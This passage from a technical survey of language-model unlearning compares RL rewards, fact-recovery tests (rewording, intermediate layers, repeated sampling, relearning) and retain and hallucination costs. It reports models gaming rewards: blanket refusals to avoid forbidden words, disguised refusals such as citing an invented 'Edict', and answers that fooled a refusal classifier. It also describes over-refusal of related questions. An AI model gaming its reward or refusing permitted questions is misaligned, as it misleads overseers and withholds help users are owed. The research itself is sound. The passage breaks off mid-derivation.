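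The final differences were small. The term-counting reward ended slightly behind the binary reward on all three types of forget question, although the abstract describes both graded rewards as consistently better. Because these rewards still only check for words, they can make training faster without improving the replacement answer.

### Rewarding refusals and ordinary answers

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards refusal on questions about the person to be forgotten and ordinary answers on similar questions about someone else. For example, a question about Stephen King in the forget set may be paired with the same question about J.K. Rowling. On the King question, the model receives half the reward for refusing and half for mentioning King. On the Rowling question, it receives half for not refusing and half for an answer close to the original model's.

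Before GRPO, a supervised warm-up trains the model on refusals. The table shows how Llama 3 8B scored when the researchers left out parts of the method. Both scores are out of 100. A lower forget score means more forgetting, and a higher retain score means the model kept more related knowledge.

| Version | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Warm-up only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
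| Full RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| No warm-up | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| No warm-up, but a prompt asks the model to forget during sampling | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| No similar questions | 19.9 | 23.6 |

Without the warm-up, the model forgot very little, presumably because it rarely refused and GRPO had few refusals to reinforce. Asking it to forget produced some refusals to learn from, but was less effective than the warm-up. Without the similar questions, the model forgot the most but also lost most of the related knowledge, because it had learned to refuse far too much.

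GRPO also learns little from questions the model already handles well, since all the answers get similar high scores. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) save groups of answers with low average scores and train on them again later. This reduced RULE's forget score from 27.7 to 24.2 and left the retain score almost unchanged at 74.1.

Another weakness of GRPO is that it gives every word of an answer the same advantage. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title reveals the fact. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead score individual tokens, giving −1 to those that carry the fact and +1 to those that belong to a refusal. They also flatten the probabilities at the positions where the fact appears. Their aggregate forget score was up to 30.5% better than the best earlier method's. Xu and colleagues still reward refusal,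 but scoring individual tokens might suit general answers too, because most words in a revealing answer are harmless.

### Four rewards compared

Balbastre and colleagues compared four rewards under otherwise matched conditions, to find out what kind of answer each one produces. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to forget ten people from RWKU, including Bruce Lee, Karl Marx and Serena Williams. Each person had a separate training run for every combination of model size and reward, both with and without a warm-up, which made 320 runs in all. The rewards were:

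- **Absence of words:** 1 if the answer contains none of PURGE's forbidden terms, otherwise 0.
- **Absence of words, with refusals penalised:** 0 if a forbidden term appears. Otherwise the score runs from 0.4 for a clear refusal to 1 for a clear non-refusal, as judged by a classifier.
- **General answer:** a score based on the judgement of another language model, GPT-5.4-nano.
- **Refusal:** the probability, according to the same classifier, that the answer is a refusal.

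For the general-answer reward, the first matching row of this table sets the score:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier detects a refusal | 0 |
| Reveals facts about the person or helps to reconstruct them | 0 |
| Is still organised around the person or the expected answer | 0.1 |
| Uses evasive filler | 0.2 if it also contains something useful, otherwise 0 |
| Contains no useful information | 0.4 |
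| Is useful but about an unrelated subject | 0.6 |
| Is useful and about the wider subject | 1 |

The warm-up trained each model on general answers of four to six sentences. It stopped once more than 10% of the model's sampled answers received the full general-answer reward, so that GRPO had something to reinforce. Without the warm-up, learning from this reward started for only five of the ten people in the 0.5B model, two in the 1.5B model, one in the 3B model and none in the 7B model. The larger models seem to have given the true answer too consistently. With the warm-up, learning started for all ten people at every size.

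Afterwards, a different language model judged each trained model's answers to 60 new questions per person. The next table gives the results for the 3B model after the warm-up. The first three numeric columns show the share of answers with each property, and the last shows the change in RWKU's forget score. All figures are medians across the ten people.

| Training | Helpful on the wider subject | Leaks facts about the person | Refusal/avoidance | Change in forget score |
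|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.000 | – |
| Warm-up only | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.083 | −0.083 |
| Absence of words | 0.600 | 0.325 | 0.733 | −0.316 |
| Absence of words, refusals penalised | 0.950 | 0.450 | 0.325 | −0.217 |
| General answer | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.825 | −0.218 |
| Refusal | 0.067 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −0.261 |

Only the general-answer reward combined high helpfulness with very little leakage at all four sizes. Its refusal/avoidance figure was also high, at 0.825, so most of the answers must have been judged both helpful and avoidant. This is possible because the refusal/avoidance label covers answers that steer around the topic as well as outright refusals. For example, an answer about martial arts in general can be helpful but still avoid the question about Lee's own style.

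Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not neutral, because the warm-up had already taught the models to give general answers. The result shows that GRPO can reinforce such answers once a model produces some, but not that this reward would do best from any starting point.

### How the models exploited the rewards

Rewarding answers only for avoiding 50 terms led the small models to refuse almost everything. After the warm-up, the refusal/avoidance figure was 0.983 for the 0.5B model and 0.992 for the 1.5B model, and their helpfulness on the wider subject was 0.058 and 0.017. The reward did not explicitly favour refusals, but a short refusal is an easy way to avoid the terms. The 7B model avoided the question much less often (0.183) but leaked facts in half its answers.

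Penalising refusals did not always prevent them either. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so if seven answers leak and score 0, one refusal with a score of 0.4 gets the same advantage as a perfect answer would. Some models also learned to refuse in ways the classifier missed. For example, when asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Karl Marx, a 1.5B model trained without the warm-up apologised and cited an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security".

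The refusal reward had the opposite loophole. A 7B model answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative." The classifier counted this as a refusal, although the model had not declined to answer.

A general answer gives the user more text than a refusal, but it can contain errors because the scoring table does not include accuracy. One 7B model's answer to the Bruce Lee question, a passage about martial arts in film, earned the full reward. It listed *The Last Samurai* among films featuring karate and mentioned a "trilogy of movies starring Jackie Chan" without naming it. Balbastre and colleagues note that the answer is generic and contains questionable details.

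### Why the forget score fell for every reward

RWKU's forget score cannot distinguish these behaviours. Jin and colleagues calculate it using ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the true answer's words that appear in the model's reply in the right order. If the true answer is "Jeet Kune Do", then "I don't know", a paragraph about fight scenes and a vague fragment all score zero. Recall ignores extra words, so a long general answer scores no worse than a short refusal.

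In the 3B results, rewarding the absence of words lowered the forget score most, but that model still leaked facts in about a third of its answers. The general-answer model leaked facts in under 2% of its answers, yet its forget score fell less. The ranges across the ten people overlap a lot, so the order of the four rewards on this score means little. PURGE's results on RWKU are also ambiguous, because a lower forget score alone does not show whether the model refused, changed the subject or made something up.

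The forget score can also change very little when the model's behaviour changes a lot. After refusal training, the 7B model refused or avoided 95% of the new questions, but its forget score fell by only 0.036. One likely reason is that RWKU also uses fill-in-the-blank prompts and adversarial attacks, while Balbastre and colleagues trained and checked their models on ordinary questions. The model may have learned to refuse questions but still fill in blanks.

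## How much of the fact can still be recovered

After an edit, a model that answers "Sweden" to the Madrid prompt may still answer "Spain" to a differently worded question. It may also compute "Spain" in its middle layers before a later layer overrides it. Researchers look for such remains in four main ways:

- **Other questions:** They reword the question, reverse it or refer to the fact indirectly. This shows whether the removal applies to the fact or only to certain wordings.
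- **Internal traces:** They read the hidden states of intermediate layers as though these were the model's final predictions, to see whether the fact still appears there.
- **Repeated sampling:** They collect many answers to one question. This shows how often the fact comes up when the model does not simply pick its most likely answer.
- **Further training:** They train the changed model a little more. If the fact returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch, the weights probably still held much of it.

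Anyone who can query a model can reword or repeat their questions. Looking for internal traces of the fact requires access to the weights, and further training usually does too.

### Why several guesses count as one success

Patil and colleagues count a fact as recovered if the true answer is among B candidates that a test produces. The recovery rate is the share of facts for which this happens:

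recovery rate at B = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ], with |Cᵢ| = B

N is the number of facts, yᵢ is the true answer to question i, and Cᵢ is the list of candidates. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is in the list and 0 otherwise.

They describe three situations in which a short list of candidates does as much harm as a single right answer. A thief can try each candidate in turn until one opens an account. A harasser can write to several possible email addresses at once without knowing which is correct. A woman who asked a company to delete her work address would hardly be satisfied if the model still reliably produced it among a handful of others.

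Success at the same B is stronger evidence for some facts than for others. Twenty blind guesses at a phone number will almost never include the right one, so finding the number in a list of 20 is strong evidence that the model holds it. If the fact is a country, blind guessing will often succeed within 20 tries. Some of the successes Patil and colleagues report may therefore be lucky guesses, and they give no recovery rate for a model that never learned the facts to compare against.

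### Six objectives compared

Patil and colleagues removed facts from GPT-J one at a time, using ROME and MEMIT. They took 587 facts from CounterFact, a set of sentence-completion prompts like the Madrid one, and 454 from zsRE, a set of short questions based on Wikipedia. GPT-J could answer all of these prompts correctly before the edits, and each answer was a single token.

Three of their objectives are fact erasure, error injection and the empty response "dummy". They designed the other three to resist recovery:

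- **Head projection** pushes the true answer out of the top k predictions at chosen intermediate layers and at the final one. At each layer the loss is max(0, p_answer − p_k + m), where p_k is the probability of the k-th most likely token. It reaches zero once the true answer is less likely than that token by a margin of m.
- **Layer-by-layer maximum entropy** flattens the predictions at those layers.
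- **Erasure with rewordings** applies fact erasure to the original prompt and several paraphrases.

The first table shows the percentage of facts recovered from intermediate layers with B = 20.

| Objective | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure | 22.2 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Empty response | 36.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 88.6 |
| Error injection | 99.2 | 98.6 | 20.7 | 89.7 |
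| Head projection | 4.4 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 53.5 |
| Layer-by-layer maximum entropy | 1.7 | 34.2 | 2.9 | 39.9 |
| Erasure with rewordings | 56.4 | 56.0 | 84.8 | 46.0 |

The second table gives the percentage recovered by rewording the prompt, again with B = 20.

| Objective | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure | 22.8 | 34.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 |
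| Empty response | 29.0 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 29.3 |
| Error injection | 20.1 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 32.6 |
| Head projection | 27.8 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 28.2 |
| Layer-by-layer maximum entropy | 27.9 | 50.8 | 18.5 | 29.7 |
| Erasure with rewordings | 29.3 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 27.8 |

ROME on CounterFact gives the clearest comparison, because all six rewrite scores were nearly equal, at 98.9% to 99.7%. Depending on the objective, someone with the weights could still recover between 1.7% and 99.2% of the facts from intermediate layers. The objective had much less effect on recovery by rewording, which ranged from 20% to 29%.

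Patil and colleagues' failed edit of GPT-J provides a baseline. When they tried the maximum-entropy objective with a form of fine-tuning, neither the true answer's probability nor the model's accuracy changed. They recovered 99.3% of the CounterFact facts from this practically unedited model through intermediate layers and 75.8% through rewording. Error injection with ROME therefore left facts about as easy to recover from intermediate layers as in an unedited model, but it reduced recovery through reworded prompts more than any other objective.

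Patil and colleagues do not explain the 99.2%. One likely reason is that error injection stops changing the model once the false answer dominates, regardless of where the true answer ranks. The false answer is also usually of the same kind as the true one, so a model trained to answer "Sweden" may still rank countries in its middle layers, with "Spain" near the top. This is less likely in a model trained to answer "dummy".

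This can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking changes on zsRE. There, error injection with ROME left traces of only 20.7% of the facts, fewer than fact erasure or the empty response, but error injection with MEMIT left traces of 89.7%. The results also depend on the model. In GPT2-XL, a smaller model, error injection with ROME again left 99.7% of the CounterFact facts recoverable from intermediate layers, compared with 64.9% in Llama 2 7B, which is close to the 62.1% for the empty response.

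Changing the editing method often mattered as much as changing the objective. With maximum entropy on CounterFact, switching from ROME to MEMIT raised recovery from 1.7% to 34.2%, slightly below the 39.2% for fact erasure. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers, as MEMIT does, may leave the fact easier to extract. They also note that MEMIT may have made weaker edits, since its rewrite scores were generally lower and it did less damage to other facts. With the empty response on CounterFact, the rewrite score was 99.6% for ROME and 87.5% for MEMIT. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

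With ROME on zsRE, however, maximum entropy left far fewer internal traces than fact erasure despite a lower rewrite score (90.7% compared with 94.8%), so weak edits do not explain its advantage there.

The comparison also favours maximum entropy and head projection because both train against the same reading of intermediate layers that the test uses. Patil and colleagues therefore ran a second internal test, based on tokens whose probability changes sharply between consecutive layers. Under this test, recovery with ROME on CounterFact rose from 4.4% to 20.3% for head projection but only from 1.7% to 2.4% for maximum entropy. But in GPT2-XL, recovery for maximum entropy also rose sharply, from 6.3% to 41.4%.

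Despite the 1.7% figure, rewording the prompt brought back 27.9% of the facts from models edited in the same way. The flattening had worked for the original wording, but other wordings could still lead to the fact. Training on paraphrases protected only against those exact paraphrases and failed when the wording differed at all. More aggressive edits reduced recovery by rewording but badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

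The wording of an empty response also affects how many facts can be recovered. With ROME on CounterFact, Patil and colleagues recovered 54.9% of the facts from intermediate layers when the reply was "I don't know", which makes more sense to a reader, and 36.8% when it was "dummy". In a separate experiment with "dummy", a single guess recovered 18% of the facts, and allowing more than 20 guesses helped little.

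### Reverse and indirect questions

A paraphrase still asks for the same thing. Peleg and colleagues built a benchmark called SUITE to test whether removal also holds when a question approaches the fact from another side. It covers four topics, which are the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and a singer's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has three kinds of question:

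- **Direct:** How many seconds after liftoff did the *Challenger* break apart?
- **Reverse:** Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- **Indirect:** After how many seconds of flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?

Every question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as recoverable if any of them reveals it, so a method that blocks 14 of the 15 gets no credit for that fact.

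Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B on a narrow dataset, with only direct questions about the *Challenger* disaster in the forget set and only related topics in the retain set. The table shows the percentage of facts still recoverable from each model. Each fact accounts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse questions |
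|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| GradDiff (suppression) | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| NPO (suppression) | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| PDU (suppression) | 12 | 24 | 92 |
| RMU (random activations) | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| JensUn (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| JensUn++ (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All six methods appeared to work when tested only with direct questions, but reverse questions recovered nearly everything after NPO, PDU and RMU. For RMU, this is probably because its effect depended on the word "Challenger", which the reverse and indirect questions do not contain.

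Peleg and colleagues then trained the models again on SUITE's broader training data. Its forget set includes reverse questions, and its retain set includes harmless questions that resemble the forget questions in wording or form. The next table compares the two training sets. A fact counts as known if at least one kind of question revealed it, and the retain score is accuracy on questions the model should still answer.

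| Method | Known facts, narrow data | Known facts, broad data | Retain score, narrow data | Retain score, broad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Training on broader data with the same objective reduced the knowledge recoverable from the NPO model by 84 points. After this training, all the methods except RMU were within 36 points of one another. Much of the improvement came from reverse questions, which only the broader data covered. Indirect questions test generalisation more fairly because they appear in neither training set, and the gains on them were smaller. The share of facts that direct or indirect questions revealed fell from 28% to 12% for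 NPO, but only from 24% to 20% for PDU and from 80% to 68% for RMU.

After Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics one after another, 3% of the facts could still be recovered from the Llama model with JensUn++, 14% with JensUn, 29% with NPO, 33% with PDU and 38% with GradDiff. Refusal training had a much smaller advantage over GradDiff on a second model, Ministral 3 3B, where the rates were 3% for JensUn++, 4% for JensUn and 6% for GradDiff. However, GradDiff had broken that model, and 94% of its replies to questions about the removed topics were gibberish, so a low recovery rate can reflect damage to the model. Questions in French and Spanish, role-playing and other jailbreaks raised the rates by at most two percentage points.

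In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included training towards false answers in a similar comparison. They used RWKU's questions about real people and removed knowledge about 30 people at a time from Llama 3 8B. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the true answer. The last column gives the highest score from seven recovery tests. Most of these rephrased or added to the prompt, but one altered the model's internal states.

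| Objective | Ordinary question | Highest score in a recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.794 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.274 | 0.538 |
| Refusal templates | 0.456 | 0.805 |
| Preference for a false answer | 0.588 | 0.673 |
| NPO | 0.869 | 0.941 |

Refusal training seemed to have removed a good deal, but the score returned to its original level when the researchers asked in another way. Training the model to prefer a false answer had a smaller effect at first, but lost less of that effect under testing. This comparison does not establish that false answers remove facts more thoroughly than refusals do, because the training methods also differed. The refusal method was simple template training, while the preference method also suppresses the true answer.

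The amount of training mattered as well. When the forget set contained ten people, none of the four methods lowered the score for an ordinary question below 0.75. With 30 people, gradient ascent lowered the score for the same ten to 0.274. In Phi-3 Mini, no method lowered the score below that of the original model, whatever the size of the forget set.

Facts from TOFU were much harder to recover. After NPO removed 10% of the invented authors from Llama 2 7B, no test scored above 0.194, and the highest score for AltPO, which trains on false answers, was 0.341. The fine-tuned model had scored about 0.73 before unlearning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues think this is because researchers who use TOFU can unlearn the exact texts the model learned the facts from. People who want to remove facts about a real person from a pretrained model rarely have all the texts it learned them from.

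They also tested Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model with a reversed question. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts was, the model output that there was no such character, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it output that he was the headmaster of Hogwarts.

### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks record only the answer a model gives when it always picks the likeliest token. Chat services usually sample from the probabilities instead, so a less likely answer appears from time to time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what happens when someone samples k answers to one question:

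leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

S is the score of one answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete leak, and E is the average over random samples. Like the budget of B guesses, the measure counts k attempts as a success if at least one of them succeeds.

To estimate leak@k, they sample n = 200 answers to each question. If c of them leak and every score is 0 or 1, the chance that a random selection of k answers includes a leak is

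1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose two of the 200 answers leak. A single answer then has a 1% chance of leaking, but a selection of 128 has an 87% chance of containing at least one leak.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU when the model samples from its full distribution. An answer counts as a leak if it implies the true one. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

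| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The figure for NPO is 0.745, compared with 0.622 for a model that never saw the authors. Most of the apparent leakage could be guessing, since an author's genre or a parent's job has a limited number of likely values. Similarly, a news article reported that a bus to the Polish town of Hel had changed its number from 666 to 669. The retrained model had not seen the article, but one of its 64 answers still gave the new number as 669.

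NPO leaks somewhat more than the retrained model, and GradDiff considerably more. BLUR-NPO leaks less. Leaking far less than the retrained model is also a problem, because someone who knew the plausible answers might notice which one was missing.

The last row shows the effect of changing the training data while keeping the loss the same. RULE (unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of the same name) repeatedly samples answers from the current model, expands the forget set with those that leak, and trains again. For 128 answers, GradDiff scored 0.835 with a fixed forget set and 0.041 with this growing one. The model's score on other authors did not get worse.

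Leakage also depends on how the model samples. Chat software can restrict sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set this share to 20%, leakage hardly increased with the number of answers sampled, even at a high temperature, which makes the choice among tokens more random. A company that runs its own model can impose this limit, but people who download the weights can remove it.

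The same arithmetic applies to refusals and false answers, although the study did not include them. If a model refuses 99% of the time and otherwise states the fact, the chance of getting the fact at least once in 128 independent attempts is 72%.

### Training the model again

Further training can bring back a fact even when no question gets the model to produce it. This recovery can also happen by accident, when a company fine-tunes an unlearned model for another purpose.

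In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods, including refusal training. They removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and measured what remained with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They then trained the models either on part of the forget set (relearning) or on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics and classifying the tone of film reviews.

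Relearning restored more of the removed facts than unrelated training did. Among the methods without special protection, suppression (GradDiff, NPO and a simplified NPO) generally resisted relearning better than refusal training or methods that scramble hidden states, such as RMU. The order could reverse under unrelated training, where RMU was more resistant than NPO on multiple-choice questions. DPO with refusals was the most resistant refusal method under unrelated training but had no consistent advantage under relearning.

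How well refusal training appears to work depends on the form of the test. Refusal methods did worst on multiple-choice questions, because a model that has learned to say "I don't know" may still pick the right option from four. When the model had to write its own answer, the refusal methods differed widely, and DPO did best. Under jailbreaks, one refusal method offered almost no protection, while another, IDK+AP, barely weakened. Suppression also resisted jailbreaks fairly well, but Fan and colleagues suspect that this was partly because these models had lost some of their ability to write coherent answers.

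Several methods add protection to an existing objective, for example by making the unlearned model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Adding such protection to NPO made the unlearning more resistant to both kinds of training. The basic objective was the same, so the difference came from how it was optimized.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports relearning results on TOFU, with a retrained model as a control. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over three forget-set sizes. The score measures how much of the removed text the model still holds, and lower is better.

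| Model | Before further training | After training on other authors | After training on removed authors | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| GradDiff | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

The same brief training on the removed authors hardly raised the score of the retrained model, which served as the control, so it was too short to teach the facts from scratch. When an unlearned model's score rises much more, the training must be restoring something the model still held. After gradient ascent, training only on other authors nearly tripled the score, although that data contained none of the removed facts.

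When the training included other authors as well as the removed ones, NPO held up best of the four objectives and RMU held up worst, both in the 3B model and in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. After training on the removed authors alone, RMU had the lowest score in the 3B model and gradient ascent had the lowest in the 1B model. These results only partly agree with Fan and colleagues' finding that suppression resists relearning better than scrambling hidden states does. Neither study tested relearning after training on false answers, so neither has a result to compare with the strong internal traces that Patil and colleagues found after error injection.

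Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that resistance depends mainly on which weights change. They support this with a method that uses no forget loss and instead sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. After training on both groups of authors, a version of this method scored 0.195 in the 3B model, better than NPO's 0.281, although it damaged general ability more. They reason that training on other authors can hardly alter weights that text about those authors does not activate, so changes to such weights survive.

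Good results before further training do not reliably predict how well a method will hold up afterwards. On TOFU, a language model judging the answers gave BLADE, a newer method that forgets under explicit constraints, a leakage score of 0.02, compared with 0.07 for PDU and 0.74 for NPO. However, *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass of training on the forget set weakened both BLADE and PDU.

The best evidence on refusals comes from Peleg and colleagues, who removed four topics at once and then trained the models further on the retain set. In all three models they tested, fewer of the removed facts could be recovered after training with JensUn++ than with any of the other methods. Starting the refusal with "Unfortunately," reduced recovery both before and after the further training. Removing topics one at a time also involves further training, which could revive topics removed earlier. With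 JensUn++ on Llama, the first three topics stayed at 0% after the fourth was removed.

Differences in how much the models initially forgot can distort all these comparisons, since a model that forgot less has less to relearn. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) controls for this by saving a model after every epoch and comparing versions with almost the same accuracy on the removed facts. In these comparisons, adding a technique that targets the less prominent components of the model's internal representations still reduced how much relearning recovered, so differences in initial forgetting did not explain the benefit.

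The contrast between RMU and NPO in the 3B model also holds despite this objection. RMU started with the lower score, 0.054 compared with 0.082, so by that measure it had removed more. After training on both groups of authors, RMU's score rose to 0.755 and NPO's to 0.281.

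## What each objective costs the rest of the model

A model that has stopped working passes every test for recovering the removed facts, so a forgetting score means little without a second score for what the model kept. After forty separate ROME edits, for example, Llama 2 7B had lost the removed facts and nearly all the others.

### Retain Cost

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, combine the two scores into one number, the Retain Cost:

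C_r = Δ_r / Δ_f

Δ_f is the drop in accuracy on the forget set and Δ_r is the drop on the retain set. A cost of 0.5 means the model lost half a point of accuracy on facts it should keep for every point it lost on facts it should forget.

They compared seven methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using RWKU's 200 famous people. They call their extended version of the benchmark, which includes the new measures, RWKU+. The retain set is demanding because its facts are closely related to the removed ones. Jin and colleagues give the example of forgetting Stephen King, which should remove the model's information about who wrote *The Shining* but keep its information about who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

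Three of the seven methods train the model towards false answers: AltPO, counterfactual tuning and counterfactual preference. Counterfactual preference prompts the model to describe the person and trains it to prefer a false passage to the original model's description.

AltPO lowered Llama's accuracy on the forget set from 0.923 to 0.281, a drop of 0.642. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 0.921 to 0.528, a drop of 0.393. The Retain Cost is 0.393 / 0.642, or 0.61.

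| Objective | Forget score, Llama | Retain score, Llama | Retain Cost, Llama | Retain Cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal templates | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Preference for a refusal | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
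| Counterfactual preference | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

On both models, each of the three methods that use false answers had a higher Retain Cost than any of the other four. A Llama that answered nothing correctly would have a Retain Cost of 0.921 / 0.923, or about 1. Counterfactual tuning had a higher Retain Cost than that, because the model lost more of what it should have kept than of what it should have forgotten.

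However, the ratio doesn't show how much each method removed. Counterfactual tuning looks so damaging by this measure partly because it removed so little, while AltPO removed more from Llama than any other method. Removing the last facts may also damage the rest of the model more than removing the first, which would worsen the ratio for the methods that remove the most.

Jin and colleagues' results on Llama 3 8B allow a comparison without this problem. Gradient ascent and training the model to prefer false descriptions both lowered the forget score from 79.6 to 41.9. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with gradient ascent and to 55.2 with the false descriptions. These figures give Retain Costs of 0.31 and 0.94, close to those in the table.

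When Jin and colleagues trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model, teaching the model to prefer false descriptions removed much less of the target knowledge, and the ratio of damage elsewhere to forgetting fell to about 0.50. With refusal templates on Phi-3 Mini, the forget score fell only from 51.8 to 51.7, too small a change to give a meaningful ratio. The damage relative to forgetting therefore depends on how strongly the training changes the model as well as on the objective.

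RWKU also provides no retain examples to train on. AltPO left general utility on TOFU unchanged when trained with a retain term, so the damage shown in the table is probably greater than it would be with one.

### Facts lost and questions refused

Refusal training and training on false answers lower the retain score in different ways. After Jin and colleagues trained Llama on refusal templates, its score on questions about neighbouring facts fell from 85.3 to 45.6, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences testing the same kind of fact fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. The model still had most of these facts but had learned to decline questions about people similar to the one removed, which is called over-refusal. Ye and colleagues also found that refusal methods lost accuracy mainly on questions.

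Training the model to prefer false descriptions lowered both scores by about 35 points. Changing the format did not recover the facts, so the damage seems to involve more than a habit of declining questions.

### Hallucination Cost

A retain score treats a refusal and a false answer as equally bad. To measure false answers separately, Ye and colleagues define the Hallucination Cost:

C_h = (R_before − R_after) / Δ_f

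R is the share of the model's output that does not count as hallucination on HaluEval, a benchmark unrelated to the removed people. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval* mainly to test whether models can recognise hallucinations. They had people label 5,000 ChatGPT replies to general requests, marking unverifiable, false or irrelevant content, and added 30,000 examples from question answering, dialogue and summarisation. Ye and colleagues do not explain exactly how they derive R from the benchmark.

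For AltPO on Llama, R fell from 0.708 to 0.454, a drop of 0.254. Dividing this by the forget-set drop of 0.642 gives a Hallucination Cost of 0.40. A negative Hallucination Cost means that R improved.

| Objective | R, Llama | Hallucination Cost, Llama | R, Mistral | Hallucination Cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | – | 0.819 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.11 | 0.772 | 0.09 |
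| NPO | 0.662 | 0.08 | 0.795 | 0.07 |
| Refusal templates | 0.851 | −0.35 | 0.764 | 0.11 |
| Preference for a refusal | 0.918 | −0.44 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.566 | 0.49 |
| Counterfactual preference | 0.449 | 0.50 | 0.335 | 0.97 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 1.24 | 0.706 | 0.77 |

For Llama, the published scores imply side effects of 1.09 for counterfactual tuning and 0.47 for counterfactual preference, which differ slightly from the published figures. The order of the methods is the same either way.

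On Llama, the three methods that use false answers lowered R by 25 to 33 points, while gradient ascent and NPO lowered it by about 5. Refusal training raised R, but probably because the model refused more often, not because it became more truthful. A refusal makes no factual claim, so it can't contain a false one, even when the model should have answered. The original Llama hallucinated on 29.2% of requests by this measure. If it refused half of all requests at random, it would hallucinate on 14.6%, and R would rise to 0.854, almost exactly the score for refusal templates. The model would be less useful, and no more accurate when it did answer. Ye and colleagues also suspect that over-refusal explains the gain.

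The Mistral results are less clear-cut. Both refusal methods lowered R, and the preference for a refusal lowered it nearly as much as AltPO did relative to the amount of forgetting. Counterfactual tuning lowered R by 11 points, hardly more than the 10 points for the refusal preference, but this was a large drop relative to the forgetting it produced, mostly because it produced so little. AltPO and counterfactual preference lowered R far more, by 25 and 48 points.

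### False texts that contradict one another

Ye and colleagues propose two causes for these side effects. One is that the false training texts often contradict each other. If a language model generates hundreds of false passages about Stephen King, one may give his birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Other contradictions are harder to spot, such as an impossible family tree that may result when the texts change his father and his grandfather independently.

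To see why this matters, suppose one text puts the university from the Madrid prompt in Sweden and another puts it in Norway. The model starts with probabilities of 0.7 for "Spain", 0.1 for "Sweden", 0.1 for "Norway" and 0.1 for everything else. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to these four logits are:

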